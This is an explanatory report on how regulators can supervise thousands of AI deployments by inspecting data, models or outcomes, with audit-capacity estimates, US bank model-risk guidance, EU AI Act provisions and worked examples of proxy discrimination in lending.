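# Regulating AI by Outcomes or by Model: Supervising Thousands of Systems Across Industries

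## Three things a regulator can inspect: data, models and outcomes

AI regulation is the laws and official powers governments use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns everyday decisions, such as who gets a loan, which job applicant gets an interview, which X-ray a doctor looks at first, and when a car brakes. To prevent harm from these decisions, a regulator can examine the data a system learned from, the system itself, or the results of its use. Each kind of examination takes a different amount of work and misses different harms, so the choice matters a good deal once there are more systems than people to examine them.

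A lender might use a computer program to decide on consumer loans. The program learns to predict who will default from the lender's records of past borrowers, which show their incomes, debts, payment histories and whether they repaid. The lender then approves applicants whose predicted risk falls below a cut-off. The trained program is a *model*, which turns inputs into a prediction, a decision, a text or an action. The lender's use of it for this one purpose is a *deployment*, and a single model can have thousands of deployments. If a software company built the model and rents it to dozens of banks, the model is an *upstream model* for all of them, and a fault in it can reach all their customers.

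A *supervisor* is a public body that continuously checks whether organisations follow the rules and can order changes. Its examiners could begin by checking whether the repayment records include people like those who apply today. If the lender used to refuse almost everyone from one district, the records contain few borrowers from there, so the model had little data on them to learn from. Examiners can also check, before any model exists, whether the records contain a variable that the law forbids lenders to use, such as race.

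Or the examiners could test the model by submitting made-up applications and recording the results. In a *paired test*, they submit two applications that differ in one characteristic to see whether the model treats them differently. In a stress test, they submit the kinds of applications a recession would bring and count how many risky loans the model would approve. Neither test has to harm a real applicant. As Gillis, Nelson and Spiess argue in *Regulating Algorithms* (2025), an algorithm is a mathematical object that people can describe and test before they apply it to anyone. Examiners can rarely do this with a human loan officer, because often nobody can write down the officer's policy in advance.

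The remaining option is to let the lender use the model and then look at the approvals, refusals and defaults that follow. An examiner can do this from a *decision log*, a record of each decision with the model version, the inputs, the output, any human override and the later result, without understanding how the model works internally. But results depend on luck as well as the lender's choices. Suppose the lender expects 4 per cent of its borrowers to default and 7 per cent do, because a large local employer has closed (both figures are illustrative). The model may have been reasonable given what the lender knew at the time, and Gillis and colleagues warn that a regulator who looks only at results will sometimes punish lenders for bad luck. In a month with few applicants, approval rates can also differ between two groups by chance, giving the supervisor a *false alarm*, a signal of harm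 from a system that is within the standard.

In *model-based regulation*, a supervisor judges compliance by examining the model, its tests and its documentation. *Outcome-based regulation* sets the results a firm must achieve or avoid and lets the firm choose the method. Such a rule can be loose, like the British Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. An *outcome standard* is stricter because it sets a limit on a measurable result, such as the gap in error rates between two groups of applicants.

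### What a rule targets and when someone checks it

A regulator can check compliance with a rule about data after training, and with a rule about models after launch. Gillis and colleagues separate "rule timing", the stage of a model's life that a rule targets, from "scrutiny timing", when someone checks compliance. Their stages are ex-ante (before training), ex-interim (after training but before use) and ex-post (after use begins).

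The stages differ in what a rule can take into account. A rule that applies before training has to be crude because its author has not seen the data. A ban on using marital status, for example, applies whatever the records contain. A rule for the trained model can depend on those records, so a supervisor can ask whether the lender had a better model available given what it knew. A rule for results also depends on outside conditions, such as who applied and how the economy performed. The stages do not exactly match data, model and outcomes. Gillis and colleagues place a ban on certain inputs before training, but a requirement for representative data in the middle stage, because nobody can test a dataset for representativeness until it exists.

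A check can come later than the stage a rule targets, but not earlier. For the lender, that leaves six combinations.

| Target of the rule | Check before training | Check before use | Check after use begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs and types of model | The lender submits its list of variables to obtain a licence | An assessor confirms that no forbidden variable went in | A racial gap appears in approvals, and an examiner looks for forbidden variables |
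| The trained model | Impossible | The lender reports how the model weighs each variable | A gap appears, and an examiner asks whether poor training caused it |
| Results | Impossible | Impossible | The supervisor compares approvals and defaults between groups |

A supervisor can save a great deal of work by using a *triggered audit*, which is an examination of a model that starts only when its outcomes signal a possible problem. Suppose checking one deployment's outcomes costs *c*, fully examining its model costs *C*, and a share *p* of deployments raises a signal. The supervisor then spends an average of *c* + *pC* per deployment, compared with *C* if it examined every model. The triggered audit is cheaper whenever *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is likely if checking outcomes costs little and signals are rare. But by the time a signal appears, the lender has already turned people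 away, and harms that don't show up in the statistics never trigger an audit.

American discrimination law already works roughly like this. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it harms one group more than another. Review starts with the results; as the court put it in *EEOC v. Greyhound*, "there can be no disparate impact unless there is a disparate impact". Once a gap is shown, the decision depends largely on the model. An employer whose screening tool selects more men than women has to show a business justification, and that means showing what the tool's designers built it to predict.

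Gillis and colleagues also concede that "before use" and "after" are hard to separate, since developers often try a model on a small scale and then adjust it. A model that changes every few weeks needs a new check before each updated version is used.

### Process rules, company rules and lawsuits

A *process rule* involves none of the three inspections. It governs how a firm works, such as who approves a model, whatever the results. The lender might have to set up a risk committee, write down foreseeable harms and name a responsible manager. An examiner enforces these requirements by reading minutes and policies. The lender can pass or fail on its paperwork alone, whether or not its model refuses the wrong people.

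Other rules apply to the whole company, regardless of which models it runs. Merger control is one example, and licensing can be another. Gillis and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Markus Anderljung and others under which firms would need a government licence to develop AI for safety-critical industries such as air travel and power generation. The examiner would check whether the firm has adequate safeguards. Some people also advocate this approach for the largest AI developers.

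A supervisor can examine a lender at any time without waiting for a complaint, whereas a court acts only on the cases brought to it. A private suit usually begins after harm, with a person who knows or suspects that something went wrong. A refused applicant may not know that a model was involved, let alone how it treated others. Lawsuits still influence firms that expect them. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the damage its system causes however careful it was, so it becomes in effect an insurer for the people harmed.

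### Why one detailed rule does not fit

Laws that skipped these choices and prescribed exactly how firms must build their models would fail, as Cary Coglianese explains in *Regulating Machine Learning* (2023). Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AI's heterogeneity matters most to a regulator, more than its opacity or autonomy. Hospitals use AI to find cancer, card companies to spot fraud, airlines to fly aircraft, and political campaigns to place advertisements. A carmaker may use one model to steer its vehicles and another to manage its supply chain. Meta has used similar image classifiers to flag harmful content and to recommend posts. What people call "an algorithm" is often several algorithms working together, and firms keep replacing individual ones. Performance can also drift without any replacement when the incoming data change.

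On this view, harm comes from how a model is used, not from the model itself, which is only mathematics, and the uses have little in common. Coglianese therefore doubts that a single AI agency could ever know enough, since overseeing algorithmic share trading takes knowledge of financial markets and overseeing a diagnostic device takes knowledge of medicine. Coglianese favors strengthening each field's existing regulators instead.

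Coglianese sorts the rules available to regulators into three types. *Prescriptive* rules tell firms how to design, train and use their algorithms, but regulators will "almost surely" never have the capacity to write such detailed rules for so many uses. *Performance* rules, which include outcome standards, specify the result and let firms choose how to achieve it. For these rules to work, the regulator must be able to define the result clearly enough to monitor it and have the capacity to do the monitoring. Voluntary guidelines that call for "fair" or "safe" algorithms do not meet this condition because they don't define how fair or safe an algorithm must be. Coglianese expects regulators to fall short of the condition in many cases, though not where the algorithm is part of a larger system that they can observe and test independently.

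That exception may be wider than it first appears. A supervisor can count the lender's approvals and defaults without testing the algorithm's performance. Someone still has to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap between them is too large. The condition is harder to meet for a model that drafts letters or answers patients' questions, because no one routinely records whether the result was good.

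Where neither prescriptive nor performance rules work, regulators have turned to *management-based* regulation, a set of process rules. The firm must look for its own risks, plan against them, train its staff and keep records, sometimes with an outside auditor. Regulators use this approach for food safety and chemical plant security. It suits a varied field because the regulator need not know as much as the firm or measure every outcome. Coglianese cites evidence that such rules can reduce risk, but finds the long-term record less clear. A firm's effort can fade into rote paperwork, and a regulator who reads only the paperwork will have trouble noticing.

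### A law that mixes the approaches

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". The lender's model is one of these, since the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance lists credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk, even when a credit agency produces the score and a different company acts on it. Models that value collateral, target marketing or monitor existing loans for signs of trouble are generally not classed as high-risk, so one bank will have some models that are high-risk and others that are not.

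The Act combines all the instruments for high-risk systems. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's text, covers data. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market) must examine them for bias. *Article 15* covers the model, which must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The article gives no figure for this level, which the provider declares in the instructions for use. *Article 17* covers process and requires a documented quality management system. Banks can satisfy most of this requirement through the governance rules they already follow, but not the parts on risk management, monitoring and incident reports.

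*Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, to check whether it still meets the Act's own requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. This falls well short of an outcome standard, because these articles set no maximum gap in approvals or maximum rate of wrongful refusals. The authorities can still act on harm. Under *Article 79* they can evaluate a system that presents a risk and require its correction, withdrawal or recall, much like a triggered audit. *Article 82* also lets them order corrections to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. For banks, *Article 74* gives this work to the national financial supervisor, as Coglianese would favour.

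Most of this does not bind the lender yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The core high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national enforcement authorities. The amended Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use before those dates unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender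 that launches its model before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design could therefore stay outside the high-risk duties for years.

### The supervisor's task

Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor has 100 examiners for 5,000 deployments in banks, hospitals, employers and vehicle fleets, an average of 50 deployments per examiner. The average would be the same if the 100 examiners were the combined AI staff of several specialised regulators, which matters because Coglianese would object that no single body could be competent in all those fields.

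The lender's model is one of the 5,000. Some deployments share an upstream model, and many will change before the year ends. The supervisor knows about them mainly from each organisation's *model inventory*, a list of the models it uses with their purpose, owner, version and risk level. Some of these lists will be incomplete. The supervisor does not know which deployments are causing harm. It must find them and get them corrected in time to help the people affected, without fully examining every deployment.

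## How many models there are and what it would cost to audit each

No public register lists every AI system in use at banks, hospitals, employers and vehicle fleets, so the supervisor has to make its own count. It can start by asking each organisation for its model inventory, but organisations differ on what a model is, so their counts can't simply be added together.

### What goes on the list

American banks have had an official definition of a model since 2011, when two federal bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance called SR 11-7. They defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories" to turn data into estimates. This covers a formula for pricing bonds as well as a program that has learned from past loans, so a bank's inventory of models is much broader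 than a list of its AI.

The definition that replaced it in April 2026 is narrower. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, a model must now be a "complex" quantitative method. This excludes simple arithmetic, as well as fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If the lender replaced its trained model with a rule refusing anyone whose debts exceeded half their income, it might turn away many of the same people, but it could leave the rule off its inventory.

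The supervisor must also decide whether to count models, deployments or versions. If the lender uses one model for credit cards, car loans and overdrafts, and updates it every quarter, it has three deployments and four versions a year. Checking each version in each use would take twelve checks a year. Banks may also define a model differently. Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025), a survey of 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, notes that one bank may count a whole credit rating system as a model while another counts each default-prediction model separately.

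Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, makes models harder to count. A single bank product may combine a rented language model, the bank's instructions to it, a data feed and fixed rules. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* advises banks to decide what belongs in the inventory by its role in decisions. The same language model could draft internal emails in one department and summarise loan applications in another. The deployment is the better unit for a supervisor trying to prevent harm, so the illustrative case counts 5,000 deployments rather than models.

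Rented systems are easily left off the inventory. An employer may buy recruitment software and begin using an AI ranking feature when the seller adds it in an update, without anyone telling the risk department. Other systems are left off because the organisation decides they are out of scope, as employers can under New York City's hiring-tool law. Deloitte found that a significant share of banks leave their human resources and marketing models outside their model risk framework, although a human resources model may decide who gets an interview. Three-quarters of the banks estimated that their inventory held at least 75 per cent of their models, but this estimate is unreliable because it depends on how many models they haven't found.

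Comparing the inventories with a second list gives a rough estimate of how many deployments they miss. Suppose organisations declare 4,000 deployments. Software sellers, asked for their customers, name 1,000 deployments, and 800 of these appear in the inventories. The inventories then include 80 per cent of the deployments that sellers know about. If they include the same share of all other deployments, the true total is 4,000 ÷ 0.8, or 5,000. That is a big assumption, because a tool that an employee built at work has no seller to report it and may be missing from the inventories more often.

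### The counts so far

Deloitte's survey, conducted from July to September 2025, found an average of 58 models at small banks, 132 at medium banks and 365 at large banks, defined as those with a balance sheet above €100 billion. The average for large banks excludes the six largest inventories, which ranged from 1,205 to 3,774 models and totalled 14,029, more than those of all the other large banks in the survey combined. Including them roughly doubles the average to about 750, assuming that all of the 31 or so large banks gave a figure. Excluding extreme values is reasonable when describing a typical bank, but a supervisor who has to cover every bank must count them.

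Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), a study of 44 banks, found a similar spread. Some model risk teams, including a few at large regional banks, manage only 25 to 74 models, while one of the biggest American banks has between 2,500 and 4,999. Differences in how banks define a model probably explain part of this. Both sets of figures include models that don't use AI, and a third of the banks in Deloitte's survey reported no AI or machine learning models.

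Other fields count AI systems in different units. The US Food and Drug Administration lists AI-enabled medical devices by authorised product, and its list had passed 1,000 entries by January 2025. One product may be in use at hundreds of hospitals or at none. US federal agencies publish an inventory of uses, with more than 1,700 in the 2024 edition, so an agency that uses one model for two purposes should list it twice. Both figures are old and probably too low for late 2026. They can't be meaningfully added to the banks' totals, which count models.

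### One full audit each

Suppose there are *N* deployments, each deployment needs *r* audits a year, and each audit takes *w* person-weeks. If each examiner works 44 weeks a year, the supervisor needs *Nwr* ÷ 44 examiners.

In the illustrative case, an audit takes four person-weeks. Auditing each of the 5,000 deployments once takes 20,000 person-weeks, a year's work for about 455 examiners. If every deployment changes each quarter and needs a new audit each time, the work rises to 80,000 person-weeks a year and requires about 1,820 examiners. The supervisor has 100 examiners, who can complete 1,100 audits a year, so they would reach each deployment about once every four and a half years. A lender might replace its model many times between audits.

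Four weeks per audit is only an assumption, so it helps to calculate how long a fixed staff could spend on each deployment. 100 examiners could spend 0.88 of a week, or a little over four working days, on each if they audited them all once a year, and about one day if they audited them all every quarter. These figures assume the examiners spend no time ordering corrections, answering complaints or appearing in court.

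Banks have full access to their own models but don't validate all of them every year. (Validation is a check by people who did not build the model.) Respondents to a Deloitte survey said that banks validate 39 per cent of their models annually and 35 per cent every two or three years. They validate the rest every five years, only once, or never. Some of this is surely deliberate, because less important models, such as those that forecast office supplies, can wait. But validation staff are also limited. Most large banks have fewer than 100, and three-quarters of all the banks surveyed assign under 5 per cent of their validation staff to AI models.

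The workload is still growing. McKinsey surveyed banks in the same regions and found that the number of validations had risen by more than 10 per cent in a year. About 80 per cent of banks expected more models to need validation the following year. *Model Risk Benchmarking* describes model risk teams taking on more AI work without more resources. Both surveys show the same trend, though banks have an interest in saying that reviews overburden them.

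Governments could hire private auditors for part of the work. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including those for aviation and nuclear cyber security. They concluded that a public body needs private help when there are many audits, but they would keep public staff on audits where the possible harm is severe, the information is sensitive and claims are expensive to verify. Hiring private auditors would move the 455 jobs to other payrolls without reducing their number, and an auditor whom the lender selects and pays has a reason to be lenient.

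### How American bank supervisors narrowed the task

Bank supervisors have faced a similar problem for fifteen years and have never tried to audit every model themselves. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked banks for robust development and use of models, effective validation, and sound governance, policies and controls. Banks validated their models, and examiners assessed how well they did it. This is mostly a process rule. It let a few examiners cover many models, but they had to trust the banks' own checks.

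The guidance had no size threshold. The agencies addressed it to every bank they supervised, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes in its comparison of the old and new texts. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, which suggests that some people had thought it did.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as a risk-based approach tailored to each bank's size, complexity and use of models. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and for models that support significant business lines. Under the full text, the Federal Reserve's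 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and the bank's exposure to it. Banks should also consider the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods.

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, sees two ways for banks to save effort. They can label a model "immaterial" and give it limited oversight. They can also use the narrower definition of a model to take models off their inventories, which KPMG calls "aggressive inventory de-scoping". A supervisor who watched only the inventories would then see the number of models fall even though the banks still made the same decisions in the same way.

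The agencies also made SR 26-2 unenforceable, so a bank will not receive supervisory criticism for ignoring it. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. In effect, an examiner can no longer fault a bank for skipping a validation, and must show that the bank's conduct was unsafe or broke some other rule. This moves supervision somewhat towards outcomes, though the agencies set no outcome standard to replace the process they relaxed.

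SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The agencies called them "novel and rapidly evolving" and promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". By early December 2026 there was no public sign of it.

The OCC has partly filled the gap on its own. On 4 November 2026 it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new official term for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. In it, the OCC suggests that banks classify risk by the consequences of failure, how much authority the system has and how much human oversight it gets, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting, yet the agent might well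 fall outside April's definition of a model. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable requirements either.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, now have their own questions, document requests and risk tiers from their umbrella group, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. These help examiners learn what AI a bank has, but they involve far less than a four-week audit of each system.

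### Auditing the upstream models

One objection to the capacity estimate is that it counts the same underlying models thousands of times. If most deployments are built on a few upstream models, the supervisor could audit those and have little left to audit.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63 per cent of the financial firms surveyed run internal workflows on foundation models (large general-purpose models) from outside suppliers. OpenAI's models were in use at 76 per cent of firms, Google's at 57 per cent and Anthropic's at 35 per cent. These figures are shares of firms, so a bank that uses OpenAI's model to write software counts towards the 76 per cent even if it uses only its own model to approve loans. The survey also found that 75 per cent of firms use older kinds of machine learning, and lenders often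 train such models on their own customers' records.

Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 deployments are built on 20 upstream models, and auditing each model takes 40 person-weeks, ten times as long as a usual audit. Auditing the 20 models instead of the 3,000 deployments would take 800 person-weeks. The other 2,000 deployments would still take 8,000, so the total would be 8,800 person-weeks, or 200 examiners, less than half the 455 needed to audit every deployment separately.

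But an audit of the upstream model doesn't show how each customer uses it. One hospital might have a nurse read every draft reply to a patient while another sends the drafts unread. If an examiner spends just one week checking local use at each of the 3,000 deployments, the total rises to 11,800 person-weeks, or about 268 examiners. The local checks take nearly four times as much examiner time as the upstream audits. An update to one upstream model could also make hundreds of local checks out of date on the same day, in addition to spreading any fault it contains.

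The upstream audits may require more staff than this example assumes. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced general-purpose AI. They call the estimate a first, simplistic one, and their audits would cover much more than lending or hiring, including the developers' security. But a supervisor with 100 examiners could still need all of them for a handful of developers before examining any banks.

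### Skipping the low-risk models

Most bank supervisors and banks would rather reduce scrutiny of low-risk models. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter supervision of low-risk AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). Banks told Risk.net, in *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, that they use scarce staff to validate models of limited importance. The usual method is to assign each model a risk tier, which determines how closely and how often someone checks it.

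Limiting audits to the riskiest systems saves more examiner time than any other reply to the claim that the supervisor cannot audit AI systems. If 1,000 of the 5,000 illustrative deployments belong in the top tier, auditing each of them once a year takes 4,000 person-weeks, or 91 examiners. The supervisor has 100, so it has enough. The claim still holds if those systems change every quarter and need a new audit each time, because that takes 364 examiners.

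The other 4,000 deployments share the remaining 400 person-weeks, which is half a day each per year. Whether that is acceptable depends on who assigned the tiers and what they were measuring. Usually the firm assigns them, and it saves itself work by putting its model in a lower tier. Deloitte found that 36 per cent of the banks using AI use it in credit decisions, but only around 10 per cent said they had any use that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The Act's high-risk category covers credit scoring of people and not of companies, so some of the difference is legitimate, but probably not all of it.

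The tiers may also measure the wrong harm. Bank supervisors developed model risk management largely to keep banks from losing money, and exposure is a sensible measure for that purpose. But a model that wrongly refuses small loans to 2,000 people may cost the bank very little. The $30 billion threshold has a similar weakness, since a wrongful refusal by a small bank harms an applicant no less than one by a large bank. A supervisor concerned with the people affected would have to rank deployments by how many decisions they make, how serious a wrong decision is and whether anyone can reverse it. Morrison Foerster lists reversibility and customer impact among the factors in the OCC's new framework, so examiners are at least familiar with the idea.

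Firms must also decide whether to assign a tier to each model or to each use of it. McKinsey warns that a firm that grades the model as a whole may miss a dangerous use, particularly when staff reuse the model for new purposes or change its instructions. Grading each use avoids this problem but gives the firm a longer list to grade. Some banks now validate lower-tier models only when something triggers a review, instead of at fixed intervals. Like the triggered audits described earlier, this works only if someone is monitoring outcomes.

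### Letting AI do the testing

The estimate of four weeks per audit might be out of date. Much of an audit is extracting data, running tests, checking documents against a standard and writing a report, and AI can now do a good deal of each. McKinsey estimates that automation saves 30 to 50 per cent of validation time. It also describes AI agents that carry out the whole sequence, from data extraction to report, and could save more. A saving of 30 to 50 per cent would reduce the 455 examiners in the illustrative case to between about 230 and 320.

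Banks' results have been less impressive so far. In Deloitte's survey, 26 per cent of banks said automation had significantly improved the efficiency of validation, 36 per cent said it had made no difference to efficiency, and 48 per cent saw no effect on accuracy. But most of the banks had automated little when they answered in the summer of 2025. Statistical tests were the most commonly automated task, at 44 per cent of banks, and only 14 per cent had automated any report writing. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these answers are weak evidence about what a supervisor could do with it now.

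For 100 examiners to audit all 5,000 deployments once a year, the human time per audit has to fall by 78 per cent, or by about 95 per cent for quarterly audits. Annual audits seem achievable if the tests are standard and the firms supply their data in a common format. Quarterly audits would leave an examiner about one day per audit to read the results, question the firm and decide whether it has broken a rule.

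Some banks use one language model to grade another's answers, but according to *Model Risk Benchmarking*, few let such a test approve a system without a person involved. A supervisor would have more reason to keep a person involved, since it may have to defend its decision to a judge. Someone also has to test the testing system, and a mistake in it would recur in every audit. Faster testing doesn't remove the limits on what any model audit can show.

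Supervisors would first have to catch up with firms in using AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 central banks and other financial regulators and found that 20 per cent had reached an advanced stage of using AI, half the share among firms. Almost half were still exploring it or not using it at all, and about as many cited shortages of training and talent. The firms' lead matters because AI also makes it cheaper to build systems that need auditing. If testing becomes four times faster while the number of deployments quadruples, testing them all takes as long as before.

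The savings from tiers and from automation multiply together. The table gives the number of examiners needed in the illustrative case, assuming each works 44 weeks a year.

| Deployments that get a full audit | Person-weeks per audit | Examiners for yearly audits | Examiners for quarterly audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 4 | 455 | 1,818 |
| All 5,000, with audit time halved | 2 | 227 | 909 |
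| The 1,000 in the top tier | 4 | 91 | 364 |
| The 1,000 in the top tier, with audit time halved | 2 | 45 | 182 |

With 100 examiners, the supervisor has enough staff for only the yearly audits of the top tier. It could audit that tier quarterly if each audit took just over one person-week, which is plausible with heavy automation. The value of these audits depends on whether the right 1,000 deployments are in the tier, and the supervisor has to choose them from lists that the firms wrote.

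## Inspecting the data

Suppose the supervisor has picked the lender's loan model from one of those lists, and an examiner starts with the records of past borrowers. An examiner who sees these records before training can stop a faulty model before it refuses anyone a loan. The examiner needs to check whether the lender may lawfully use the inputs, whether the records represent the people who will apply, and whether they contain errors or material that someone planted.

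### What each check takes

To check the inputs, the examiner needs the list of variables and the law's list of forbidden ones. The examiner also needs the training code or logs, because the lender's paperwork may leave out a variable that the program used. For personal data, the examiner also needs to know where each item came from and why someone first collected it.

Checking representation is harder, because the examiner needs to know which group each past borrower belongs to and who is applying now. Even when the proportions match, the records may include too few members of a group. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of applicants and 1 per cent of 2,000 training records. That is 20 people, and if 4 per cent of them defaulted, the model has about one default to learn from. The examiner also can't tell from the records how refused applicants would have repaid, because they never got a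 loan.

The examiner finds errors by comparing a sample of records with the original documents. Random sampling works well for common errors. If 5 per cent of the records are wrong, a sample of 400 will usually give an estimate between 3 and 7 per cent. Errors are common in credit data. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) cites a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission report in which 21 per cent of sampled consumers had a confirmed error in at least one of three credit reports. If one group's files contain more errors than another's, the model will probably judge that group less accurately.

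Specialists have tools for much of this work. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) examined two checklists for governments buying AI to see which requirements an expert could verify. Experts could measure how often the people labelling the data agreed with each other, find outliers and probable labelling mistakes, and measure imbalances between groups if they had the group labels. But they couldn't reliably tell what these measurements meant for results. For example, frequent disagreement among people labelling street photographs doesn't by itself show how much worse a car trained on the photographs will drive. It was also unclear which statistics would show that data from one city are good enough for another.

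Data can also be accurate and representative but measure the wrong thing. Shen and colleagues describe healthcare algorithms that use the predicted cost of treating each patient as a measure of how ill the patient is. Minority patients with less access to care cost less to treat, so they appear healthier than they are, even if every bill in the dataset is correct. The examiner has to ask what the hospital wanted to know and whether cost is a good measure of it.

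### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers most of these points for high-risk systems. In the European Commission's text, the provider's data practices must address the origin of the data, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, the labelling and cleaning, and the assumptions about what the data measure, which would cover the hospital's mistake about cost. The provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs, as the lender's refusals do. It must also take steps to prevent and correct those biases.

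The datasets must also suit the people and places the provider intends the system for. A provider can combine several datasets to meet this requirement. Labels count as part of the data under the recital that explains the article's purpose, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*. If a system involves no training, the quality requirements apply only to its testing data.

Article 10 doesn't ban any particular input, so the examiner has to look for bans in discrimination and privacy law. It also sets no numerical limit for errors or for gaps in representation. The examiner will find it hard to fault a provider who has documented a serious effort to make the data "sufficiently representative", unless the shortfall is obvious. Deliberate tampering with the data comes mainly under Article 15, which calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

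The examiner may also find that the lender has no record of its borrowers' ethnicity, because European privacy law restricts the collection of such data. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also secure the data, control access, record their reasons, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The article also allows, but does not oblige, organisations that use high-risk systems and those that build or use other AI systems to do the same under these conditions.

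These safeguards protect borrowers, but they make outside checks harder. The lender may have to run the comparison itself and give a private auditor only the results. An examiner who arrives a year later may find that the lender has deleted the data needed to repeat the comparison.

### Why banning an input does not ban its effect

Suppose a lender receives applications from two groups of 1,000 people each, and the law forbids it to use group membership. Postcode A is home to 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. The lender's model approves only the applicants who live in postcode A.

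| | Live in postcode A (approved) | Live elsewhere (refused) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Second group | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The lender passes a check for forbidden variables because group membership was never an input, but people in the second group are still only a quarter as likely to get a loan as people in the first group.

Banning postcodes as well would fix this example, because the model has no other input. Real models have many, and inputs that each weakly predict a person's group can together predict it well. Suppose each input alone identifies the group correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of 11 such inputs is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a vote of 25 about 85 per cent. Real inputs overlap, so it would take more of them to reach the same accuracy, but a lender may have hundreds.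 An examiner checking the inputs one at a time would see nothing suspicious.

Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, showed that a model can often predict a mortgage applicant's age group or marital status from other loan data. Gillis used a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston survey of mortgage applications made in 1990, with more than 40 variables on each applicant's finances, credit history and property. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by age or marital status, so Gillis removed each of these in turn and tried to predict it from the remaining variables. The score was 0.84 for age (whether the applicant was older or younger than the local median) and 0.9 for marital status, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.84 means that, given one applicant from each age group, the model would correctly identify the older one 84 per cent of the time. Lenders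 with data on shopping or phone use could probably make more accurate predictions.

Gillis then simulated a lender. The Boston data don't show who defaulted, so Gillis estimated each applicant's chance of default from the banks' decisions to approve or refuse, and adjusted the estimates to match published default rates. A machine learning model trained on 2,000 borrowers, without race as an input, predicted the risk of 2,000 others. It gave minority borrowers a higher median risk than white borrowers. When Gillis removed the ten variables most closely correlated with race, the gap narrowed but did not close. Some of the narrowing occurred because the model had less information to tell any two borrowers apart.

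Because the defaults are simulated, we can't infer much about real lenders from the size of the gap. A gap in predicted risk also doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in income or debt. But the predictions of age and marital status used real applications, and they show that removing a column doesn't remove the information. Whether a model uses that information depends on what it is predicting. Better data on wealth make race less useful to the model if race matters only as a rough sign of wealth. But if age itself affects the risk of default, better data on everything else help the model infer age.

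In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule under which a lender could answer a discrimination claim by showing that none of its inputs was a close substitute for a protected characteristic. A lender like the simulated one might have used that defence even though the gap remained. The department dropped the provision from its final rule in 2020.

Removing an input can even widen a gap. In another of Gillis's examples, two groups are equally able and equally likely to repay, but colleges discriminate against one of them. A model based only on college attendance will rate that group as riskier. If the model also includes group membership, it can treat the lack of a degree as weaker evidence of low ability in that group, and the two groups' predictions move closer together. In an earlier essay with a similar mortgage simulation, Gillis and Spiess also concluded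 that restricting inputs could increase pricing gaps. Using race this way may be illegal, though, even to reduce a gap.

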